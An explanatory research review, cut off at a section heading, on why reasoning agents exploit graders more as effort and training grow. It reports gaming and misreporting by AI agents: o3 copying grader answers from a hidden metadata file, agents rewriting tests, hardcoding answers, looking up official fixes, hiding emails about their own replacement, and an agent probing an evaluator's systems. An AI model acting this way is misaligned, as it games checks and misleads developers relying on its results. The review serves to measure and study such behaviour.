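# Why more capable reasoning agents find and take more exploits

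## What an exploit is and how more reasoning could lead to more of them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs commands, reads and writes files, and checks its own results. Developers train and test agents on scored tasks. The score is only a proxy for the work the developer wants, and agents sometimes find an exploit, which is a way to raise the score without doing the work. Models trained to reason at length tend to do this more than others, but the reason is less clear. Longer reasoning may help an agent find more ways to cheat, or it may change how the agent chooses between cheating and doing the work, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

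*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run by o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The agent received a 50-megabyte log from a software service and had to write to a file the identifiers of all requests that matched a given time window and some error codes. The intended method is to parse the log with a script, filter it, remove duplicates and write the result, which takes roughly eight tool calls. o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder and found a metadata file that the instructions never mentioned. This file contained the matching identifiers, already computed for the grader's use. o3 copied them into its output file, completing the task in two tool calls.

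The answer was correct, so the run passed. But the benchmark's logging had flagged the agent's read of the metadata folder, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. When Thaman removed the agent's access to the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

### The terms

o3 used an exploit, which is an unintended way to score well on a task without doing what its designer meant it to require. The grader is whatever turns an agent's work into a score, whether a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. NIST, the US standards body, wants graders to capture what the evaluator intends and to resist gaming. It adds that being able to write and run code gives an agent many unintended ways to score well.

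This definition doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, so Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) use a different definition in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests, and they count a program as a hack only if it scores at least 0.8 on those tests and below 0.1 on the complete set. Under that rule, o3's run would not count as a hack.

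The exploit rate is the share of runs in which an agent attempts or uses an exploit, depending on the study. Thaman counts an attempt to crash the grader as an exploit even though it earns no credit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against pooling rates from different set-ups. It recommends that each study state its rule for what counts as an exploit, its number of independent runs, and whether the agent could inspect the tests.

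Most researchers call the behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, but they disagree on the difference. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the names as synonyms. Thaman uses specification gaming as the wider term, for doing what a task literally says but missing its purpose, and reward hacking for targeting the measurement itself. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. This report uses "exploit" to cover all of these.

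The more important distinction is whether the fault lies in the scoring rule or the environment. Sometimes, as *AI Finds A Way* puts it, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, and the designer has to change what earns reward. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a flaw the agent can exploit. o3's run is of the second kind, because the grader required the right identifiers, but someone had left them in a folder o3 could read.

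### What "more capable" can mean

The claim that more capable agents exploit more runs together three different changes.

Replacing a model with a stronger one changes its size, data and training, along with the developer's efforts to discourage cheating. The exploit rates in Thaman's benchmark, which range from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, therefore cannot show on their own that greater capability causes more exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale from comparisons of this kind.

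A developer can also give a model more reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for reaching graded answers through long reasoning. Raschka describes the basic recipe in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A checker returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The checker is a symbolic algebra program for mathematics and a compiler or a set of tests for code. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that published the recipe for its R1 model, rewarded the answer and its format but did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning. A line of reasoning that ends in an exploit the checker accepts therefore gets the same reward as one that reaches a correct answer honestly.

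Finally, a user can ask the same model for more reasoning effort. OpenAI describes this setting as guidance on how much to think, with levels that run from "none" to "max" on some models. Changing the effort level affects more than reasoning, even though the model stays fixed and this seems the cleanest of the three to experiment with. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort*, the setting governs everything the model outputs, and lower effort also means fewer tool calls. An agent at high effort thinks for longer and also looks in more places, and o3's exploit began when it looked in a folder.

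Developers also train the effort levels into the model, for example by penalizing each token more heavily when the prompt asks for low effort. Raschka reports that the top setting of DeepSeek's V4 model adds an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." That instruction might well make a model search harder and cheat less, independently of how long it reasons.

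### Finding, taking and habit

To use an exploit deliberately, an agent needs one to exist, has to find it, and then has to take it. Finding means coming to recognise that an exploit is available. Taking means using it once found. Over any set of runs:

exploit rate = P(an exploit exists) × P(found) × P(taken once found)

In the log task, the metadata file supplied the first factor, listing the folder led to the second (finding), and copying was the third (taking). Thaman set the first factor to zero for that exploit by removing the folder. This is the simplest form of hardening, which means changing a task or grader so that exploits are absent, out of reach or worthless. When an experiment changes only the agent's effort and keeps the tasks the same, the first factor stays the same, so any change in the rate must come from finding or taking.

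The search hypothesis is that longer reasoning helps an agent find more exploits but doesn't make it more willing to use them. The agent opens more files, reads the tests more closely and notices more of what the designer overlooked.

According to the payoff hypothesis, more reasoning changes how often agents take the exploits they find. The agent compares the payoffs of the exploit and the honest route, allowing for the work saved, the risk that the honest route fails, and any chance of detection and penalty. The comparison is easy when the exploit takes two tool calls and the honest route takes eight. More reasoning could change the decision in either direction, because it might persuade an agent that the exploit is safe or that the user would object to it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly argue that extra effort should lower the exploit rate if models exploit by instinct and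 reason in broadly aligned ways, but could raise it if they exploit on purpose.

How often a model takes exploits can change while its ability to recognise them stays the same. Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on flawed tests until it exploited them in 40% of its answers, then switched the reward to the complete tests. The exploit rate fell to 6% within 20 training steps and later to 3%. Throughout, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and by what mechanism. The model consistently answered all three questions correctly for about 73% of the exploits. When the researchers brought the flawed tests back, the model returned to an exploit rate of 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Explaining an exploit on request is easier than spotting one unprompted,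 so the 73% measures what the model could recognise and may overstate what it noticed while solving problems. The model also wasn't told about the switch, and the change in how often it took exploits came from training, which doesn't mean it worked out that they no longer earned reward.

A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new kinds. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that each model found about 35% of them when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Most of that gap seems to come from how often each model took the exploits it found, although Qwen may also have searched less when it wasn't asked to.

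According to the habit hypothesis, the model takes an exploit out of habit formed in training, without search or calculation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* how such a habit can form in a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems with another language model as the only grader. Such graders sometimes accept an empty answer, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". At each step the model produced 256 answers, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average for their problem. When the model happened to give an empty answer and the grader accepted it, that answer became more likely.

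Lyu and colleagues predicted which empty answer would take hold first by multiplying how often the model gave each one at the start by how often the grader accepted it. This method was correct in all 12 main runs in which an exploit took hold. Using only the acceptance rate was correct in six, and using only the starting frequency was correct in two.

In one of their pairings, the grader accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, yet the model took up "{" first, because it was already producing it several times as often. This is hard to explain as calculation, since an agent weighing payoffs would have chosen "Thought process:". In three of the four runs that set a frequent answer against a better-accepted one, the better-accepted answer displaced the early winner later in training. Training over tens of thousands of answers can thus give a model the same habit that calculation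 would have favored, without the model weighing the payoffs itself.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large agents. The researchers had planted the empty answers by fine-tuning, and no exploit took hold within 300 steps in control runs without the planting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does find that the step at which a model discovers a flaw during training varies widely, from 68 for one flaw to 478 for another. Models discover flaws sooner when those flaws go together with good work early in training. So an agent may already have found exploits, over many training runs, before an evaluator gives it its first task.

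Habit fits the three-factor product badly, because an agent acting from habit uses an exploit it has not recognised. Allowing for it takes one more term. Where an exploit exists, the rate becomes:

P(found) × P(taken once found) + P(not found) × P(used anyway)

The simple product holds as long as the last probability is close to zero, but there is little evidence on how close it is. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which agents used one. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent's own writing named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In the other 277, some agents may have acted out of habit, but some may equally have recognised the shortcut without writing it down. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that models choose exploits deliberately. It offers good evidence that some models acknowledge the rules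 of a game in their reasoning and then dismiss the legitimate options. It also finds that a model that exploits once nearly always does so again, but this is weak evidence of deliberate choice because habits repeat too.

### Why the total rate cannot say what changed

Suppose an agent works on tasks that all contain an exploit, and habit plays no role. In this invented example, the agent finds 20% of the exploits at low effort and takes half of those. At high effort, it finds 50% and takes 40% of those.

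| Illustrative case | Found | Taken once found | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| High effort | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Only finding changes | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Only taking changes | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The agent has become less willing to take the exploits it finds, even though its exploit rate has doubled. An evaluator who records only the exploit rate might conclude that reasoning has made the agent more willing to cheat. The evaluator can't tell from that rate alone how much finding and taking each changed. The rate would also have doubled if finding had risen to 40% and taking had stayed at 50%, or if finding had stayed at 20% and the agent had taken every exploit it found.

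The effects of the two changes do not add up in percentage points. The change in finding alone would add 15 points and the change in taking alone would remove 2, for a net rise of 13, but the actual rise is 10. The 3-point difference arises because the lower rate of taking also applies to the newly found exploits. The changes do combine as ratios. The rate of finding was multiplied by 2.5 and the rate of taking by 0.8, which gives an overall factor of 2.

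It helps to measure how often an agent finds exploits separately from how often it takes the ones it finds, but the second rate can fall even when the agent treats each exploit as it did before. Suppose an agent takes half of the easy exploits, which it finds at any level of effort, and a third of the obscure ones, which it finds only at high effort. If 100 tasks contain 20 easy exploits and 30 obscure ones, the agent finds 20 at low effort and takes 10, or 50%. At high effort it finds all 50 and takes 20, or 40%. To distinguish this effect from a drop caused by the agent weighing whether to take an exploit, an evaluator has to compare how often it takes the same exploits at both levels of effort.

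A measured total is little help in working out the separate rates of finding and taking. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on programming tasks whose stored history could contain the official fix. The agent read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting, with one run per task at each level. If habit played no part, each total is the product of the two rates, and neither rate can be smaller than that product. Both were therefore at least 75% at the higher setting. At low effort at least one was below half, but we can't tell which from these figures.

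## Measuring whether exploit rates rise with reasoning

More reasoning effort has raised exploit rates in most experiments so far, by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly five times the original rate. Reasoning training usually raises them too, by an amount that depends on the grader and on what the model learned beforehand. General capability shows no consistent relationship with cheating. These results vary partly because researchers count exploits differently.

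### How to measure the effect

The cleanest experiment runs one model on the same tasks at two levels of reasoning effort, with the same tools, prompt and time limit. The evaluator can then count the tasks where the agent used an exploit only at high effort and those where it did so only at low effort. These counts are useful because the total number of exploited tasks can be similar at both levels even when many of the tasks are different.

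Effort levels with the same name aren't comparable across models. As Sun and colleagues point out, developers produce them in different ways. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3 cuts off its reasoning when it reaches a token budget. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a budget that covers both reasoning and tool calls. An evaluator can compare low and high effort for one model, but should also record how many tokens the model used at each level.

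Higher effort also gives an agent more chances to cheat within a single run. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours to improve the way another model learns. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the median number of submissions tested rose from 4 to 16, and the median number of lines of code edited rose from 18 to 246. Suppose each submission has a 2% chance of containing an exploit, whatever the effort. A run with 4 submissions then has a 7.8% chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of containing at least one exploit, and a run with 16 has a 27.6% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The exploit rate per run more than triples, although the agent is no more likely to cheat on any given submission. Someone who relies on the agent's work needs the rate per run, but the rate per submission is better evidence of whether reasoning changed the agent's behaviour.

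Evaluators should count failed attempts as well as successful exploits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The agent tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, so a count of successes would have left it out.

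Counting only successful exploits also mixes an agent's willingness to exploit with its skill. If an exploit consists of passing a faulty test along with several sound ones, the agent has to solve most of the problem to succeed. More reasoning makes it a better programmer, so the count can rise even if the agent is no more willing to exploit.

Measuring exploit rates also requires a way to detect exploits. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the expected answers or edit the test files. It compared three detectors with human review: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. But a judge may miss more exploits in the longer transcripts that high reasoning effort produces, which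 would make the measured effect of effort too small. People could check for this by reviewing a sample of transcripts from each effort level.

Finally, an exploit rate needs an interval around it. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate p over n runs, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If an agent exploits in 10 runs out of 100, the interval is 5.5% to 17.4%, and for 20 runs out of 100 it is 13.3% to 28.9%. These intervals overlap, but a direct test of the difference shows that if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance slightly under 5% of the time, so overlapping error bars don't prove that effort made no difference. Zero exploits in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

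The confidence interval covers only random variation between runs of the same test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that simple changes to a prompt can noticeably change how often models exploit. Even a hundred runs of one prompt are a poor guide to the exploit rate under another, so an evaluator should repeat the comparison with several wordings.

### Reasoning effort

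Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the broadest test of effort, in eight settings. Five of them involve no coding.

| Setting | Task | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Withholding the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Mark each email "read" or "ignore" | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the email assistant more often than one that suggests replacing a Slack assistant |
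| Sales | Record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter | Reaching the quota by logging invalid sales |
| Data entry | Save answers to several tasks, one of which has an empty description | Inventing an answer to the empty task |
| Coding (easy and hard versions) | Solve a programming problem when one of the tests is wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score best | Choosing that answer |
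| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it promises a high reward |

The researchers tested six models at low and high reasoning effort. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. Gemini 3 Pro and the OpenAI models used their built-in low and high settings. All six models had a higher average exploit rate at high effort, with the largest effect in the OpenAI models, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six. If effort made no difference, six independent comparisons would all show an increase only 1 time in 64. These comparisons aren't fully independent because they used the same test settings, but their agreement is still some evidence that exploit rates rise with reasoning effort.

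The averages hide a lot of variation across models and settings. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort lowered its exploit rate. In the sales setting, more effort made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. For them, it seems that a little reasoning reduced cheating and a lot of reasoning brought some of it back. A test that compares only low with high effort would miss the initial drop.

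Some of these measures are also imperfect. In the coding settings, an agent has to pass every test to count as cheating, so greater skill could explain part of any rise. In the customer service and email settings, the score is the difference between two rates, with negative values set to zero. With a limited number of runs, a model that treats both cases alike will still score above zero about half the time. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the overall effect "weakly positive", which seems right.

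Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a much clearer rise on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which go east, and the model has to work out a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer labels each train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels, for example "train 0 goes east", without finding any rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, which a real rule still passes but a list of names fails.

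They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 1,000 puzzles at three levels of effort, with one attempt at each puzzle. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Effort | Tokens used | Puzzles solved honestly | Puzzles passed with a list | Lists as a share of puzzles not solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4.9 million | 68% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 13.1 million | 80% | 83 | 40% |

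With more effort, the model solved more puzzles honestly and also cheated more. When it couldn't find the rule at low effort, it almost always failed honestly, but at high effort it passed two out of five of the puzzles it hadn't solved by listing the labels. Greater skill can't explain this, because listing the labels takes hardly any skill. Chance can't explain it either, since the 95% interval for the high-effort rate runs from about 7% to 10%.

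However, this result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, and long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OLMo-3 32B, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 16.0 million tokens on the same puzzles and never passed with a list. So the length of its reasoning alone doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini turned to lists at high effort.

Evidence from coding agents is less clear. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, to measure how much agents' scores depend on looking up answers. The tasks come from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs that programmers have since fixed in public code. The experiment compared scores in a standard harness (the software that runs the agent and its tests) with scores in a strict one, which removes the code's stored history and blocks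 most internet access so that the agent can't easily find the official fix. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |

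For Opus 4.8, the drop roughly doubles between the three lower effort settings and the two highest. For GPT-5.5, it grows steadily but by less. For Opus 4.6, it doesn't grow, and both newer Claude models depended more on lookups at low effort than at medium. Jain gives no error bars, so differences of about a point may be noise.

The drop in score is also a poor estimate of the exploit rate. Cursor had a second model read transcripts of Opus 4.8 running at maximum effort on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The second model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, but the strict harness lowered the score on that benchmark by only 14.1 points. So Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed the bug anyway in most of the runs where it looked up the answer. The strict harness also blocks honest uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, which has the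 opposite effect of making the drop larger.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and promotes a private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But Jain reports that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. Jain also reports that agents made more attempts to cheat when the prompt told them to work without stopping, so the size of the drop depends partly on the prompt Cursor chose.

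Sun and colleagues found the largest effect of effort. In their experiment, GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix nearly five times as often at extra-high effort as at low. Both their study and Cursor's gave agents real bugs with the answer within reach, but Sun and colleagues counted every time the agent read the fix, whether or not it needed to, which may be why their figures are so much larger. An evaluator who recorded only the drop in score could easily have concluded that effort made little difference.

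### Reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four open-weight models before and after reasoning training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3 32B. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo to 170%, with DeepSeek at 56%. At these rates, a model that cheated in 10% of runs before training would cheat in 13% to 27% afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

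In three of the pairs, the earlier model answers without long reasoning and the later one reasons first. The comparison therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of reasoning during the test. Skill also affects the comparison, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data entry task to cheat.

The OLMo pair avoids the first problem because both versions write out their reasoning. But OLMo's developers had fine-tuned the earlier version on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which had already been through reasoning training. The earlier version may have picked up a tendency to cheat from these examples. If so, the 32% increase understates the effect of reasoning training on a model that starts without that tendency.

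In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave small models an arithmetic game that involves combining numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test, so it could solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The researchers counted a run as an exploit when the test passed but the arithmetic was wrong.

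They first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them whenever the test passed. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these were exploits. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but most began to within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were cheating in more than 96% of runs. Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

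The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead. In a further experiment on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were exploits. The models began cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. Reinforcement learning seems to amplify a tendency the model already has, so the same training can produce very different exploit rates depending on what the model learned beforehand.

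Thaman found a far larger difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), with a similar difference in all four task families. The intervals treat every step of a task as a separate observation. If exploits cluster within tasks, the true uncertainty is greater, but probably not by enough to explain a difference this large.

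The comparison still doesn't isolate reasoning training. Both models start from the same base model, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero therefore differs from V3 both in having the reinforcement learning and in lacking the fine-tuning that may have taught V3 to behave well. A clean test would measure V3 before and after adding only reinforcement learning. The V3 and R1 pair comes closer to that and showed a 56% increase, although on different tasks.

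Helff and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the checker. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the faulty checker, which accepts lists, and the other with the strict checker, which renames the trains. The first copy earned similar rewards under both checkers until about step 250. After that, its reward from the faulty checker kept rising while its reward from the strict one levelled off. By the end the two rewards were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, because the copy had learned to cheat. The second copy, whose checker did not reward cheating, developed no such gap.

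Longer training may have had a similar effect on a released model. OLMo-3 32B never passed a puzzle by giving a list, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did so on 13 of the 1,000. Helff and colleagues found no lists from models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, though they had to presume which OpenAI models had received it.

### Capability across models

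If capability itself caused cheating, the models that do best on a benchmark should also exploit it most. In Thaman's benchmark, they don't.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% |
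| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The two most successful models have almost the same success rate, but one never cheated and the other cheated in nearly 12% of cases. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. Thaman finds that training style is a better predictor. Models trained mainly through reinforcement learning on reasoning, such as o3 and R1-Zero, cheated more than those with broader training. The two Claude 4.5 models had cheating rates of zero on these tasks, but both cheated occasionally on harder versions.

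AISI also found no clear trend. The institute used a language model as a monitor to count cheating attempts in transcripts from its cybersecurity tests, where agents have to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models didn't try more often. The institute attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them, including training meant to make them behave well. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher. If stronger models hide their cheating better, the monitor could also be missing an upward trend.

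Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that stronger models cheat less. They asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined them. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might combine joining, grouping and filtering in a single query. The researchers measured cheating as the difference between the two scores. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

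Some of this was certainly cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But a program can also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones because of unintentional bugs, and weaker models write more bugs. The upper end of the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, which unintentional bugs would produce too. SpecBench is good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of weaker models' work, but much less reliable evidence of how often those models cheat.

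Zhao and colleagues also increased computation in another way, by letting the agents keep revising their programs. The gap remained, and with some agents the worst cases became worse. Their measure may be imperfect, but this suggests that extra work can go into passing the visible tests without improving the program.

The train puzzles more clearly support the idea that stronger models can cheat less. GPT-5 passed only 4 of the 1,000 puzzles by listing the labels, compared with 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort and 368 for the still smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 solved more of the puzzles honestly, so it had fewer occasions to fall back on a list. This only partly explains the difference, because GPT-5 also failed many of the hardest puzzles and still rarely listed the labels.

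Other studies suggest the opposite. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the evidence on capability "mixed". It cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks on which more capable models generally cheated more, except for Claude models. In Cursor's results, newer Claude models depended more on lookups, but GPT models didn't follow the same pattern. The survey also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR, an independent evaluator, had tested in the same set-up.

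Yet some of the strongest models of late 2026 rarely cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that on the same tracker Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models that cheat least means little, but the gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

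The low OpenAI scores, a few months after METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, may mean that OpenAI had reduced cheating in its newer models, but they don't prove it, because METR and Gray Swan used different tasks. Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, so low scores on a public benchmark don't guarantee low rates of cheating in real work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models write that they might be in a test, although they had little access to most models' full reasoning.

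When the exploit rate rises after a developer switches to a new model, these comparisons do little to identify the cause, because the switch usually changes capability, training and effort together. Running the new model at several effort levels on the old tasks will show how much the rate depends on effort. Separating the effects of capability and training is harder and generally requires saved versions of the model from different stages of training.

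## Testing whether reasoning reveals more exploits

If more reasoning raises the exploit rate by revealing more exploits, three kinds of experiment should show it. An evaluator can ask the agent to look for exploits and count how many it finds at each level of effort. The evaluator can also tell the agent about the exploit in advance. If effort only helps the agent find exploits, it should then no longer affect the exploit rate. Finally, the evaluator can take a run in which the agent discovered a flaw and rerun it from just before and just after the discovery. Researchers have tried a version of each experiment, but apparently nobody has yet combined one with a comparison of effort levels. Their results suggest that agents exploit much more when an exploit is easy to find, but that many agents don't use exploits they know about.

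### Asking the agent to look for exploits

An agent may behave well only because it has misunderstood its situation. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid-based safety tests into text and gave them to language models. One test measures whether an agent lets itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached roughly the maximum safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, the environment shut it down, and it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

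Asking an agent to look for exploits helps distinguish ignorance from restraint. EleutherAI built coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. One of the easiest is to insert a particular string as a comment, and one of the hardest is to alter the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. Each problem description also contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the agent could work out the exploit. When EleutherAI told models to look for these exploits, Llama models were much worse at finding them, and a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters missed many kinds. A low rate of exploits by such models in ordinary use would therefore be weak evidence of restraint. There is stronger evidence of restraint in Qwen 3 32B, which found about as many exploits as GPT-OSS 20B when asked but used far fewer when not asked.

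Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *Terminal Wrench*. They told agents to find ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 runs and a second round on the most promising tasks, they confirmed exploits in 331. A later account of the audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), counts 409 exploitable tasks, or 22%, even though the agents had no access to the grader's source code.

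The table shows how the runs in the second round ended. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Exploited | Solved honestly | Neither | Exploits as a share of runs not solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.6 may be the best of the three models at finding exploits, even though it exploited in the smallest share of its runs (45%, compared with 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for GPT-5.4). It often solved the task honestly despite the instruction, but when it didn't, it found a working exploit more often than the other two. This ranking is only suggestive, because the mix of tasks that each model failed to solve honestly was different.

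To apply this test to reasoning, an evaluator would give one model the same instruction at low and high reasoning effort, on tasks with known exploits, and run each exploit the model reports against the grader. If the number of working exploits doesn't rise with effort, a better ability to find exploits is unlikely to explain a rising exploit rate on those tasks. If the number does rise, reasoning can help the model find exploits, but the model may not look for them when it is working on the task and nobody has asked it to.

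### Showing the agent the exploit

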